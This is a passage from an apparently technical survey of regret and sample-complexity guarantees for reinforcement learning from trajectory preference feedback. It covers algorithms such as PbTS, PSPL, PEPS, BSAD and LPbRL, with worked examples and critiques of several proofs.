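There are two smaller gaps. First, the theorem excludes an event of probability δ, on which the agent could keep incurring regret forever. Second, the matrix argument requires the agent to play each policy with exactly the probability that it is best, but DPS samples from a normal distribution that is not the exact posterior for answers of ±½.

### A finite-time bound using the previous policy

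*Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) obtains a regret bound that holds for every T by changing how the second policy is chosen. In each round, its algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), draws one transition model P and one reward r from the exact posterior and plays the best policy for them as π₁. For π₂, it reuses π₁ from the previous round. The total regret of π₂ is therefore that of π₁ shifted by one round, so it is enough to bound one and double it.

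Write V(π; r, P) for the expected reward of π under reward r and transitions P, and mark the true ones with a star. Given the data so far, the sampled environment has the same distribution as the true one. The expected value of the best policy therefore equals the expected value of V(π₁; r, P), the value that π₁ has in the sampled environment. This allows Wu and Sun to write the expected loss of π₁ as the sum of two errors:

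- Model error: V(π₁; r, P) − V(π₁; r, P⋆)
- Reward-difference error: [V(π₁; r, P⋆) − V(π₂; r, P⋆)] − [V(π₁; r⋆, P⋆) − V(π₂; r⋆, P⋆)]

The model error comes from mistakes about the transitions, which the agent observes. The reward-difference error includes two terms for π₂ that cancel in expectation, because the agent fixed π₂ before drawing r and so the sampled and true rewards give π₂ the same expected value. Comparisons cannot determine the value of a single policy, but adding these terms turns the error in that value into an error in the difference between two policies, which the judge's answers measure.

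The split also removes the problem of identical trajectories. If every posterior draw gave last round's policy again, the reward-difference error would be zero, which is correct because the posterior would then assign probability 1 to that policy being the best.

Theorem 5.4 bounds the Bayesian regret by

Õ(uT + H² d_P √(T log N_P) + κ d_R √(T log N_R))

where Õ hides logarithmic factors. The dimensions d_P and d_R are eluder dimensions of the class of transition models and of the class of reward differences between trajectories, in a version that sums absolute errors instead of squared ones. N_P and N_R are bracketing numbers, which measure the size of each class by counting how many narrow bands are needed to enclose all its functions. The number u is a threshold: the agent skips the comparison when two rewards drawn from the posterior disagree by less than u, on average, about the difference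 between the trajectories. The number of comparisons is at most of order κ² d′ log N_R / u², where d′ is the usual eluder dimension of the reward differences at scale u/2. With u = 1/√T, the regret is of order √T.

The theorem requires rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, an environment drawn from the agent's prior, and a known link, possibly nonlinear, whose slope is at least 1/κ. For S states and A actions, both dimensions are at most about SA, log N_P is about S²A, and log N_R is about SA. This gives regret of order H²S²A^(3/2)√T + κ(SA)^(3/2)√T. The reward term is larger than the asymptotic DPS rate by a factor of about A√(S/H), but the bound holds for every T.

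For a logistic link, Wu and Sun calculate κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H), so the bound can be very large even for short episodes. The bound also applies only to Bayesian regret, whereas their separate algorithm for linear MDPs has a worst-case regret bound.

### Sampling value functions

DPS and PbTS both maintain a model of the transitions. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, instead sample a Q-function, which gives the expected total reward for taking each action in each state and acting optimally afterwards. The agent plays the action with the highest sampled value in each state, and the opponent is again the policy from the previous round.

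Their Theorem 4.1 bounds the regret after T rounds by order H√(dTβ), with probability at least 1 − δ. Here d is the Bellman eluder dimension, a version of the eluder dimension for Bellman errors. A Bellman error is the gap between a Q-function's value at one step and the reward plus the best value at the next step. The factor β is of order κ² log(HN/δ), where N is the bracketing number of the class, so κ again multiplies the regret bound. A companion theorem gives nearly the same bound on expected regret. Both theorems assume that the class contains the true Q-function and is closed under the Bellman update, which computes values at one step from those at the next.

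The class must also contain every average of Q-functions that the posterior can produce. This makes little difference for linear Q-functions, because the enlarged class is still linear. But a finite class can become much larger, because T answers can form 2^T different datasets. log N can then be as large as T log 2, in which case the regret bound grows in proportion to T. Feng and Fu acknowledge this problem and leave open which other classes avoid it.

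The treatment of transitions is also incomplete. The judge's answers concern rewards, and recovering the reward from a Q-function requires the transition probabilities. The main analysis assumes the agent knows these probabilities. Feng and Fu suggest estimating them by counting and give an error of order 1/√t after t rounds. But the accuracy for a given state-action pair depends on how often the agent has visited it, and an agent that settles on a good policy may stop visiting many pairs.

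One step of Feng and Fu's proof appears to need repair because it bounds the error of the sampled Q-functions at individual state-action pairs, as if the judge's answers measured the value of each pair. Adding a constant to every reward changes the Q-function but not the answers, so no number of comparisons can remove this error unless the prior fixes the constant. Wu and Sun avoid the problem by working only with reward differences. Feng and Fu also give κ = 2 for the logistic link, when it should be at least 4. The √T rate is plausible, but this theorem supports it less strongly than Wu and Sun's does.

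### Starting from an offline dataset

An agent often has offline comparisons before it starts to act. Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), from *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026), first updates the agent's prior with N of these comparisons. It then runs the same loop as DPS, with two independent draws, two policies and one comparison per round. After T rounds, it outputs the best policy for the most probable reward and transition model.

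The aim here is to find a good final policy, so the theorem bounds simple regret, the expected shortfall of that policy alone.

The rater who supplied the offline data may have misjudged the reward and answered inconsistently. The rater's estimate of the reward vector is the true vector plus normal noise with standard deviation 1/k, where k measures knowledge. The probability that the rater prefers one trajectory to another is a logistic function of b times their difference in reward, where b measures decisiveness. With b = 0 the answers are random, and when b is large the rater almost always chooses the trajectory that looks better to them. Agnihotri and colleagues derive an upper bound γ on the probability that the rater picks the worse trajectory.

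Their Theorem 4.4 states that, with probability at least 1 − 3δ, simple regret is at most

√(20 q S²AH³ ln(2TSA/δ) / (2T(1 + L) − L))

where L = ln(SAH/δ) and q = 2exp(−N(1 + γ)²) + exp(−N(1 − γ)³/4). For a fixed N, simple regret falls at a rate of √(S²AH³/T), so about S²AH³/ε² rounds are enough for an ε-optimal policy. The theorem requires N > 2 and a sufficiently decisive rater. It also assumes that every state has a positive probability at every step under some policy. Since this includes the first step, an episode must be able to start in any state.

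The factor q falls exponentially as the offline dataset grows, and this part of the result is hard to accept as stated. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, H = 10, δ = 0.1, and 200 offline comparisons with γ = 0.05, the formula puts simple regret below 0.0002 after a single online round. But q does not depend on which states the dataset covers, so the figure would be the same if all 200 comparisons were between the same two poor trajectories. Agnihotri and colleagues say that low coverage increases the bound on the rater's errors, but their formula for γ contains no measure of coverage. The exponential improvement can hold only for datasets that already contain enough information about good behaviour, and the theorem does not state this condition explicitly.

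### Which of these algorithms can run

DPS is practical in small environments. Sampling from Dirichlet and normal distributions is easy, and value iteration takes about HS²A operations per draw. The main additional computation is maintaining the SA × SA matrix M.

The other algorithms assume exact samples from a posterior that usually has no simple form. For PbTS, planning is ordinary value iteration when the state space is small and the reward adds up over steps. The transition posterior is also easy to sample with a Dirichlet prior. The reward posterior is harder to sample because a normal prior combined with logistic answers does not give a normal posterior. Wu and Sun suggest bootstrapping, which refits the model to randomly perturbed data and treats each fit as a sample. Bootstrapping has worked well in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the regret theorem does not cover the approximation.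 PbTS also applies to rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, but no efficient planning method is known for them, even with few states.

Feng and Fu likewise identify posterior sampling as the bottleneck and assume that the agent can compute the best action for any sampled Q-function. They report no experiments.

Agnihotri and colleagues give a version of PSPL that can be run. It keeps each online comparison with probability 0.75 and each offline one with probability 0.6, adds noise drawn from the prior, and fits the reward and transitions to the result. Two such fits replace the two posterior draws. This version had lower regret than DPS in RiverSwim and Mountain Car over five runs, even though DPS also started from the offline data. It also performed better than an optimistic algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues, but that comparison is less fair because their algorithm received no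 offline data. In a text-to-image test, where each trajectory was the series of steps that turns noise into an image, PSPL's sample images scored higher than those from DPS. The simple regret theorem applies only to the version with exact posterior samples, which none of these experiments used.

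## A dueling bandit at every state: PPS and PEPS

DPS and its successors estimate the hidden reward and then plan with it. In 2020, Xu and colleagues obtained finite-time guarantees without estimating a reward, and believed these were the first in the field. They built on dueling bandits, in which an agent tries to find the best of a fixed set of options by asking a judge to compare any two of them and getting noisy answers. Xu and colleagues run one dueling bandit at every state, with the A actions as its options.

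The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. Each option is therefore an action followed by a fixed policy until the episode ends, and the judge compares the resulting trajectories.

In the setting for PPS and PEPS, each state belongs to one step of the episode, so S counts the states across all H steps and is at least H. Rewards are scaled so that the best policy earns at most 1 from any state, which makes an error of ε = 0.1 a tenth of the largest possible value.

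### PPS: working backwards with a simulator

Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) assumes a simulator that can start from any state. It begins with the states of the last step and works back to the first. At each state s, it does the following:

1. The bandit routine proposes two actions, a and a′.
2. The simulator starts at s, takes a, and follows the policy π̂ that PPS has already learned for the later steps. It then does the same with a′.
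3. The judge compares the two partial trajectories, and the routine receives the answer.
4. When the routine has found a good enough action, PPS adds it to π̂ and moves to the next state.

Running a dueling bandit at every state replaces one search over A^S policies with S searches, each over A actions. With 20 states and two actions, a single bandit over all policies would have about a million options, while PPS runs 20 bandits with two options each.

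How accurate each bandit has to be follows from the performance difference lemma. Consider policies that follow the best policy π⋆ for the first few steps and π̂ for the rest. Switching after 0 steps gives π̂, and switching after H steps gives π⋆. The total shortfall of π̂ is therefore the sum of H differences, each between two policies that switch one step apart. Two such policies behave identically until step h, where one takes π⋆'s action and the other takes π̂'s, and both follow π̂ afterwards. This gives

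V(π⋆) − V(π̂) = Σₕ E[ Q(s, π⋆(s)) − Q(s, π̂(s)) ]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s and then following π̂, and the expectation is over the states that π⋆ reaches at step h. The bandit at s compared actions by taking each one and then following π̂. If each bandit chooses an action whose Q-value is within ε/H of the best, each of the H terms is at most ε/H, so the total is at most ε. Mistakes at later steps do not multiply, because they affect both Q-values in a term.

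The bandit measures accuracy in win probability, not reward. Xu and colleagues' Assumption 1, that a policy's winning edge is at least C₀ times its advantage in expected reward, converts one into the other. The routine has to find an action that no other action beats with probability above ½ + C₀ε/H. OPT-Maximize, an existing bandit algorithm, needs order A log(1/δ)/η² comparisons to reach accuracy η. With η = C₀ε/H and S states, this gives Corollary 4:

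- Comparisons: order H²SA/ε² · log(S/δ)
- Simulator steps: order H³SA/ε² · log(S/δ), because each comparison uses two trajectories of at most H steps

With S = 10, A = 2, H = 5 and ε = 0.1, the allowed loss per state is 0.02, and each state needs 5,000 comparisons. The total is 50,000 comparisons and 250,000 steps, before constants and logarithms. If the judge's win probabilities are a logistic function of the difference in expected reward, C₀ is about 0.23, and the factor 1/C₀² multiplies the number of comparisons by 19. With δ = 0.1, the logarithm multiplies it by another 4.6, bringing the total to about 4.3 million comparisons.

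### PEPS: reaching each state without a simulator

Without a simulator, the agent must reach a state before it can compare actions there. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) gives the agent an artificial reward of 1 for reaching the chosen state s and 0 everywhere else. The agent can observe this reward, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn to reach s. Xu and colleagues use EULER, an optimistic algorithm.

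When an episode reaches s, the agent stops following EULER, takes the action a that the bandit routine proposed, and then follows π̂. The next time it reaches s, it takes a′ instead. The judge then compares the two continuations. After N₀ episodes, the agent fixes its choice at s and turns to the next state.

Let μ(s) be the highest probability with which any policy can reach s. The proof ignores states with μ(s) below ε/(2S), since together they can reduce the policy's value by at most ε/2. It shows that the agent reaches every other state s at least μ(s)N₀/2 times. EULER helps because its regret is smaller when the best achievable reward is small, and the best achievable artificial reward is μ(s). With a standard regret bound of order √N₀, the number of episodes required would be proportional to 1/μ(s)², but with EULER's bound it is proportional to only 1/μ(s).

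In Corollary 6, one of two guarantees for PEPS, the agent requires the same accuracy, of order ε/H, at every state. PEPS then needs the same number of comparisons as PPS, but its step count is larger by a factor of S/ε because a state that the agent can reach only with probability ε/(2S) takes 2S/ε episodes per visit.

For Theorem 7, the agent spends the same number of episodes on every state and accepts whatever accuracy the visits allow. With a bandit routine whose cost grows as 1/η², the resulting error at s is about

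ε_s = ε / (2√(μ(s)SH))

States that are hard to reach get larger errors, but these errors matter less. If π⋆ visits s with probability P(s), the total error is ΣP(s)ε_s. P(s) is at most μ(s), so P(s)/√μ(s) is at most √P(s). The S probabilities P(s) add up to H, so their square roots add up to at most √(SH) by Cauchy-Schwarz. This sum of errors is therefore at most ε/2, and the states that the proof ignored account for the other half of ε.

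Corollary 8 applies this theorem with Beat-the-Mean, a bandit algorithm that does not need a target accuracy in advance. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and uses the same example as before.

| Guarantee | Steps | Comparisons | Steps in the example | Comparisons in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPS (Corollary 4) | H³SA/ε² | H²SA/ε² | 250,000 | 50,000 |
| PEPS, equal accuracy (Corollary 6) | H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε | H²SA/ε² | 50 million | 50,000 |
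| PEPS, equal episodes (Corollary 8) | H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε | HS²A/ε² | 25.5 million | 100,000 |
| Lower bound | HSA/ε² | SA/ε² | 10,000 | 2,000 |

### What the extra factors of S pay for

In Corollary 8, one factor of S comes from exploring separately for each state, and the other comes from episodes that miss the state being explored. A step has S/H states on average, and if the agent is equally likely to land in each of them, reaching a particular one takes S/H episodes on average. The leading term for steps is exactly S/H times that of PPS.

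The comparison count also grows by S/H, but this increase seems avoidable. At a state that the agent can always reach, the bandit keeps requesting comparisons until the episodes run out and achieves an error of order ε/√(SH), which is smaller than the ε/H that the guarantee requires. Suppose the agent instead stops requesting comparisons at a state after order H²A/ε² of them. The error at each state is then at most the larger of the two targets, so the total error is still of order ε. The comparison count falls back to H²SA/ε², and the step bound stays the same. This limit would give the better rate for both steps and comparisons, whereas Xu and colleagues describe their two corollaries as a trade-off between the two.

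The limit would also close a gap in the proof of Theorem 7. The proof bounds the number of comparisons by the total number of episodes, which includes a term of order S⁴AH²/ε for the episodes EULER needs to learn to navigate the environment. The theorem omits this term, although it is 5 million in the example.

The theorem includes the corresponding term for steps, S⁴AH³/ε, but Xu and colleagues omit it when they compare rates. This term is smaller than the leading term of Corollary 8 only when ε is below 1/(S²H), which is 0.002 in the example. At ε = 0.1 it is 50 times larger than the leading term, and it also has a cubed logarithmic factor.

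### Lower bounds and experiments

The lower bounds in the table come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent observes rewards. Xu and colleagues say, without giving a proof, that these bounds carry over directly to learning from comparisons. The number of comparisons in PPS exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H², and the leading term for steps in Corollary 8 exceeds it by a factor of HS. Because the lower bounds don't account for the agent seeing only comparisons, they can't be used to determine how much of this gap is due to the missing rewards.

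Xu and colleagues tested PEPS against DPS and EPMC in two environments. One was a 4 × 4 grid world, where the agent moves right or down from one corner to the opposite one and can collect rewards of 1/3 on the way. The other had random transitions, 20 states and 5 steps. The judge was logistic, with either almost no noise or so much noise that the probability of each answer was nearly linear in the reward difference. Over 32 runs, PEPS did better than both baselines in both environments, except in the grid world with the noisy judge, where it was no better. Its lead in the random environment was more than two standard deviations. In the grid world with little noise, it almost always found the best policy.

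These experiments barely test the theorems. The agent had only two to eight episodes per state, whereas the bounds require thousands of comparisons per state. The tested version also replaced EULER with Q-learning and ran the bandit of whichever state the agent reached. Xu and colleagues tuned several settings of PEPS but used default settings for DPS and EPMC, two algorithms designed for low regret rather than for finding a good final policy.

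### What PPS and PEPS require

The judge has to compare partial trajectories, which are single actions at the last step. With a simulator, the agent could instead show complete episodes with the same beginning, because that beginning would add the same reward to both. In PEPS, the two episodes usually reach s by different routes, so the judge has to ignore everything before s. Such a comparison makes no sense if the quality of an ending depends on what came earlier.

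The bandit routines also need the win probabilities to be consistent. Take three policies, ordered from best to worst, and call the excess of a win probability over one half an edge. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the best policy's edge over the worst to be at least as large as the edge between either neighbouring pair. The stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no larger than the sum of those two edges. OPT-Maximize needs strong stochastic transitivity, and Beat-the-Mean needs both conditions. Both conditions hold if win probabilities are a linear or logistic function of the difference in expected reward, but they can fail when randomness causes reversals or cycles in the preferences between policies. A two-phase version of PEPS does not need the triangle inequality. It learns to reach every state before requesting any comparisons and estimates μ(s), so it can then give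 OPT-Maximize a suitable target for each state.

Both algorithms need a finite set of states that the agent visits repeatedly. Their guarantees cover only the quality of the final policy. PEPS sends the agent to every reachable state, however bad, and Xu and colleagues leave regret to future work.

### BSAD: comparing batches

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, keep the backward search but have the judge compare batches of trajectories. They therefore do not need Assumption 1. Their algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), works on all states of a step at the same time:

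1. On the way to step h, the agent favours actions that lead to states it has rarely visited.
2. At the state it reaches, it picks an action that could still be the best and uses it on B visits, each time followed by the policy already learned.
3. It picks the challenger with the highest plausible chance of beating that action and uses it on the next B visits.
4. The judge says which batch has the higher average reward.
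5. When every state at step h has an action that beats all others with high confidence, the agent moves back to step h − 1.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the judge never makes a mistake about the averages. Even with this judge, batches are necessary for the same reason as in the lottery example. In their version, the better action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and slightly less than 1 otherwise, so it wins only 10% of single comparisons against an action that always gives 1. In batches of seven, it wins 52% of the time, because a single reward of 10 lifts the batch's average above 1.

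Their Lemma 1 guarantees that the best action wins most comparisons if B is at least 8R²/Δ², where R is the largest possible reward of a trajectory and Δ is the smallest gap in expected reward between the best action and another. If the smaller payment in the example is 0.5, Δ is 0.45 and the lemma requires batches of about 4,000, although batches of seven are enough. Using the lemma also requires knowing Δ in advance.

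With batches of this size, BSAD finds the exact best policy with probability at least 1 − O(δ) after a number of episodes of order

SA³H³R² log(1/δ) / (Δ²p²)

Here p is the probability of reaching the least accessible state under the policy that reaches it most often. S now counts the states at a single step, so the bound is not directly comparable with that of PEPS. For fixed p the bound is linear in S, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but if the environment scatters the agent evenly over S states, p is 1/S and the bound grows as S³. BSAD has to find the best action even in states that are almost unreachable, which PEPS can ignore. It also needs a unique best action in every state, since a duel between two equally good actions would never end unless the agent knows Δ.

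A gap-dependent bound allows much lower regret in the long run. The agent sets δ = 1/T, runs BSAD, and then plays the resulting policy for the remaining rounds. Exploration takes on the order of log T episodes. The final policy is wrong with probability of order 1/T, which adds only a constant to the expected regret, so the total is of order log T. The same method with PEPS would give regret of order T^(2/3), because the error of its policy falls only as the inverse square root of the exploration time.

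The constant in front of log T can be very large. With two states at each of five steps, A = 2, R = 1, Δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the constant is 800,000 episodes, so exploration would use up all the rounds unless T is above about 13 million. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that regret must grow with log T in linear MDPs even when the agent observes rewards. Its lower bound is proportional to 1/Δ, whereas the BSAD bound is proportional to 1/Δ².

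Zhang and colleagues tested BSAD on a two-step environment built from their example. With batches of 2 or 4, it settled on the wrong action, as expected from the win rates of 19% and 34%. With larger batches, it found the best policy, and the number of episodes it needed first fell and then rose as the batches grew. BSAD learned about as fast as Q-learning with observed rewards and ran in 0.17 seconds, compared with 4.6 and 5.9 seconds for two methods that fit a reward model.

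From these results, they suggest that reward models may be unnecessary. Reward models can overfit the comparisons and give wrong values for unfamiliar trajectories, and BSAD avoids both problems. But a reward model also lets one answer inform the agent about many states, as the regression in DPS does, while an answer in BSAD concerns only two actions in one state. The results come from a tiny environment with an error-free judge, which hardly tests this disadvantage.

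### Comparisons that change the next state

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) studies a different kind of dueling bandit at every state. A recommendation system, for example, shows a user two items, observes which one the user clicks, and moves to a new state that may depend on both. The judge compares the two items, not the trajectories that follow, and preferences can change arbitrarily between episodes. An item's quality is its Borda score, the probability that it beats an item drawn at random.

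The learner estimates these scores by showing a random pair with probability ρ at each state. Random pairs add regret of order ρT, and noise in the estimates adds regret of order √(T/ρ). Choosing ρ of order T^(−1/3) balances the two and gives regret of order T^(2/3). Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that with A items per state, the optimal rate is (H³SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. If the pair did not affect the next state, the rate would be lower by a factor of H^(1/3). In the hard case used to prove the lower bound, the comparisons that reveal the best item also lead to bad states for the rest of the episode. Tsuchiya and colleagues note that neither this problem nor learning from trajectory comparisons reduces directly to the other.

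### Doing without the table of states

A robot with a camera almost never records the same image twice, so it cannot run a separate bandit for each state. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, compare whole policies instead. Their algorithm, like their later Sign-SZPO, compares the current policy with slightly changed versions of it. It collects several judges' preferences on each pair of trajectories, inverts the link function to estimate the difference in reward, and averages over many random changes to find how to improve the policy. It uses no reward model but requires a known link function.

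The bound on its distance from a stationary policy includes the term d²√(log n)/√n, where d is the number of policy parameters and n is the number of answers per pair of trajectories. Even with ten parameters, n must be about 120,000 to bring this term below 1. Sign-SZPO uses batches, as BSAD does. Zhang and Ying's bound on the size of the gradient for Sign-SZPO has a floor inversely proportional to the fourth root of the batch size, so halving the floor requires batches 16 times as large.

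*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also requires every policy the agent tries, including the slightly changed ones, to satisfy safety constraints. Judges also say whether individual trajectories are acceptable, and the agent takes smaller steps as it approaches a safety limit. To reduce noise, the agent generates both trajectories of a pair from the same random seed, so they are identical until the two policies choose different actions.

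Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a nearly optimal safe policy, not just a stationary one, after order ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ comparisons, up to logarithms. They point out that the leading term does not depend on d, but it is the larger of the two only when ε is below 1/d⁵. In their experiments, the algorithm stayed within the constraints throughout training. An earlier method came closer to the highest reward but repeatedly violated the constraints.

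## Known and unknown transitions: logistic preference-based reinforcement learning

Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning (LPbRL), Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm, estimates the hidden reward, unlike PPS, PEPS and BSAD. Its regret bounds hold for every T under the logistic link. One version assumes that the agent knows the transition model and the other learns it, so comparing their bounds shows how much the regret bound grows when the transitions are unknown.

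### One score or one label per episode

LPbRL builds on work in which the agent receives one piece of feedback per episode. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) give the agent the sum of the episode's rewards, because a person asked to score every action of a self-driving car might refuse or take too long. The agent knows how often it visited each state-action pair, so it can estimate each pair's reward by linear regression of the totals on the visit counts.

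With one episode per round and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, an optimistic agent that knows the transitions has regret of order SAH√T. That agent is hard to run, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse Thompson sampling. Its regret bound is (SA)^(3/2)H√T with known transitions and S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√T with unknown ones, provided SA is at least H. Learning the transitions multiplies the bound by √(SH).

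Their regression uses the visit counts of the actual trajectory instead of the policy's expected counts. The agent observes the actual counts exactly, so errors in its transition model do not distort the reward estimate.

Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduce the feedback to a binary label. An episode succeeds with probability σ(w·φ(τ)), where σ is the logistic function, and the agent tries to succeed as often as possible. If w has length at most W, the regret, counted in lost successes, is of order

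[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd)(d³ + W^(3/2))]√T

plus a term that does not grow with T. Here κ covers the scores of single trajectories, not differences between them.

Chatterji and colleagues describe a label as weaker feedback than a comparison. Pacchiano and colleagues, who share an author with them, argue that comparisons add a difficulty that labels lack. The second view seems closer to the truth, because an agent with labels can manufacture comparisons. It obtains a label for each of two trajectories and discards the pair if the labels agree. If they differ, the probability that τ₁ is the successful one is

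σ(r₁)(1 − σ(r₂)) / [σ(r₁)(1 − σ(r₂)) + σ(r₂)(1 − σ(r₁))] = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is exactly a Bradley-Terry comparison, although the agent may have to discard many pairs. The reverse is impossible, because comparisons do not reveal whether both trajectories are good or both are bad. Labels also remain informative when the agent repeats a trajectory, unlike comparisons.

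### Rewards that depend on the whole trajectory

In LPbRL, the hidden reward is w·φ(τ), and the d features in φ(τ) need not be sums over steps. Suppose the agent sees a red or blue light in the first step, with equal probability, and chooses between two buttons in the second. The reward is 1 if the button matches the light. A single feature describes this reward. However, a policy that looks only at the current state is right half the time, while one that remembers the light is always right.

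With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, about 1.7 million histories can precede an action. There are therefore 2 to the power of 1.7 million deterministic history-dependent policies, compared with 2⁵⁰ that use only the current state and step.

When the features add up over steps, the best policy for LPbRL needs no memory. The agent of Chatterji and colleagues may still need memory, because it maximises the probability of success. If its score is very low halfway through, it has a reasonable chance only if it takes risks, but if its score is high, it should avoid them.

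### Estimating the weights

Let x = φ(τ₁) − φ(τ₂) for each past comparison, and let o be 1 if the judge preferred τ₁ and 0 otherwise. LPbRL fits w by regularized maximum likelihood, which means maximising

Σ [o log σ(w·x) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(w·x))] − (λ/2)‖w‖²

At the maximum, Σ σ(w·x)x + λw = Σ o x, so the fitted probabilities match the observed wins except for the effect of regularization. For example, suppose there is a single feature x, which equals 1 in all ten comparisons, and τ₁ wins seven. Without regularization, the estimate solves σ(w) = 0.7, which gives w = 0.85. With λ = 1, it solves 10σ(w) + w = 7, which gives about 0.58.

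The agent knows that w has length at most W, but the maximum may lie outside this range. In that case, LPbRL uses the allowed vector whose left-hand side in the equation above is closest to that of the maximum. Call the result ŵ. With M = κλI + Σ xxᵀ and features of length at most B, the confidence set contains every w with (w − ŵ)ᵀM(w − ŵ) ≤ ρ², where

ρ = 2κ(√λ·W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tB/(κλd))))

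after t rounds. The true w stays in this set in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor κ is again the cost of converting errors in probability into errors in reward.

### Ruling out policies and choosing a pair

Write φ(π) for the expected features of a policy. An agent that knows the transitions can compute φ(π) exactly. In each round, LPbRL goes through these steps:

1. It computes ŵ from all earlier comparisons.
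2. It keeps every policy π that no other policy beats by more than the uncertainty. For every π′, the estimated advantage (φ(π) − φ(π′))·ŵ plus γu(π, π′) must be at least zero.
3. Among the policies it has kept, it chooses the pair with the largest u(π₁, π₂).
4. It runs both policies, asks the judge to compare the trajectories, and updates its data.

Here u(π, π′) = √(zᵀM̄⁻¹z) measures the uncertainty about the difference z = φ(π) − φ(π′), and γ is a confidence radius. The two policies LPbRL compares can differ a lot, which keeps the comparison informative, but both are still plausible candidates for the best policy, which limits the loss.

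The matrix M̄ = κλI + Σ zzᵀ uses the expected feature differences z, while M uses the actual differences x. LPbRL needs M because the judge sees actual trajectories, so x determines how accurately the agent can estimate w. But regret depends on expected features, and the proof has to show that u(π₁, π₂) cannot stay large. The linear-bandit argument for this works only if the matrix is built from z.

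Pacchiano and colleagues connect the two matrices by proving that, with high probability, in every direction

M̄ ≤ 2M + 84B²d log((1 + 2T)/δ)·I

The average of x is z, and the average of a square is at least the square of the average, so an actual comparison adds at least as much to M, on average, as the expected difference adds to M̄. M can fall below M̄ only by chance, and the logarithmic term accounts for this. When measured with M̄, the radius becomes γ = 2ρ + α, where α = 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)).

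With known transitions, a single matrix would probably be enough. Efroni and colleagues keep only the matrix of actual visit counts. They prove that the uncertainty of a policy's expected counts is at most the average uncertainty of its actual counts, which the standard argument bounds. The same step should work for differences between two trajectories.

### Theorem 1: regret with known transitions

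Suppose LPbRL has kept π₁. Then the estimated advantage of the best policy π⋆ over π₁, computed with ŵ, is at most the uncertainty γu(π⋆, π₁). Replacing ŵ with the true w changes this advantage by at most another γu(π⋆, π₁), so the loss from playing π₁ is at most 2γu(π⋆, π₁).

With high probability, π⋆ is also among the policies that LPbRL has kept. The agent could have chosen the pair (π⋆, π₁), so the pair it did choose is at least as uncertain. The loss is therefore at most 2γu(π₁, π₂), and the same holds for π₂. Adding up the rounds and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

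Regret(T) ≤ 2γ√(2dT log(1 + TB/(κd)))

The published algorithm and theorem use ρ + α instead of γ = 2ρ + α, which affects only the constant. Since γ is of order (κ + BW)√d, the regret is of order (κ + BW)d√T, ignoring logarithms.

Neither S nor A appears, because the agent can compute the features of every policy and only the d weights are unknown. However, d can itself depend on S and A, since describing a trajectory by its visit counts takes SA features. Similarly, B can be as large as the horizon H if the features are sums over steps and each step's features have length at most 1.

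The abstract's bound, SHd log(T/δ)√T, seems to contradict this, but S probably doesn't mean the number of states there, because the proofs often use S for the bound W on the length of w. Pacchiano and colleagues also remark that the regret grows with √κ, but only the part of ρ that comes from regularization grows this way, and the other part keeps the full factor κ.

### A state the agent rarely reaches

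In a simple two-step example, every episode starts in state 1. A safe action always leads to state 2, and a risky action leads to state 2 with probability 0.95 and to state 3 with probability 0.05. State 2 is worth 0. State 3 is worth either 4 or −4, and the agent does not know which, so the risky action has an expected value of either 0.2 or −0.2.

Until the agent reaches state 3, every trajectory ends in state 2, so every comparison is between trajectories of equal value. Each answer then has a 50% chance under both rewards, and no number of such comparisons can tell the rewards apart. The first comparison between state 3 and state 2 is nearly enough to do so. The judge prefers state 3 with probability 98.2% if state 3 is worth 4 and 1.8% if it is worth −4, so one answer shifts the odds between the two rewards by a factor of 55.

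An agent that knows the transitions knows about the 5% chance from the start. With one feature for each final state, the safe action has expected features (1, 0) and the risky one has (0.95, 0.05). These differ, so LPbRL keeps comparing the two actions.

This example also shows why the correction α is needed. After 20 rounds, M̄ has grown by 0.1 in the direction that separates states 2 and 3, as if the agent had learned something. But there is a 36% probability that the agent has not yet reached state 3, in which case M has not grown at all. When the agent reaches state 3 on the risky trajectory, M grows by 2 in a single round.

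Now suppose that the agent has to learn the transitions. It has tried the risky action ten times and reached state 2 every time; the probability of such a run is 60%. From these counts, it estimates that the risky action always leads to state 2. The estimated features of the two policies are then identical, so LPbRL as described so far treats a comparison between them as uninformative. The agent might choose the safe action forever and lose 0.2 per episode if state 3 is worth 4. It needs a separate reason to repeat an action that it has tried only ten times.

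### The transition bonus

The second version of LPbRL adds a bonus for rarely visited state-action pairs. Chatterji and colleagues had derived this bonus for learning from labels. For any function f(τ) with values between −η and η, the bonus bounds the error in the expected value of f that comes from using estimated transitions instead of the true ones.

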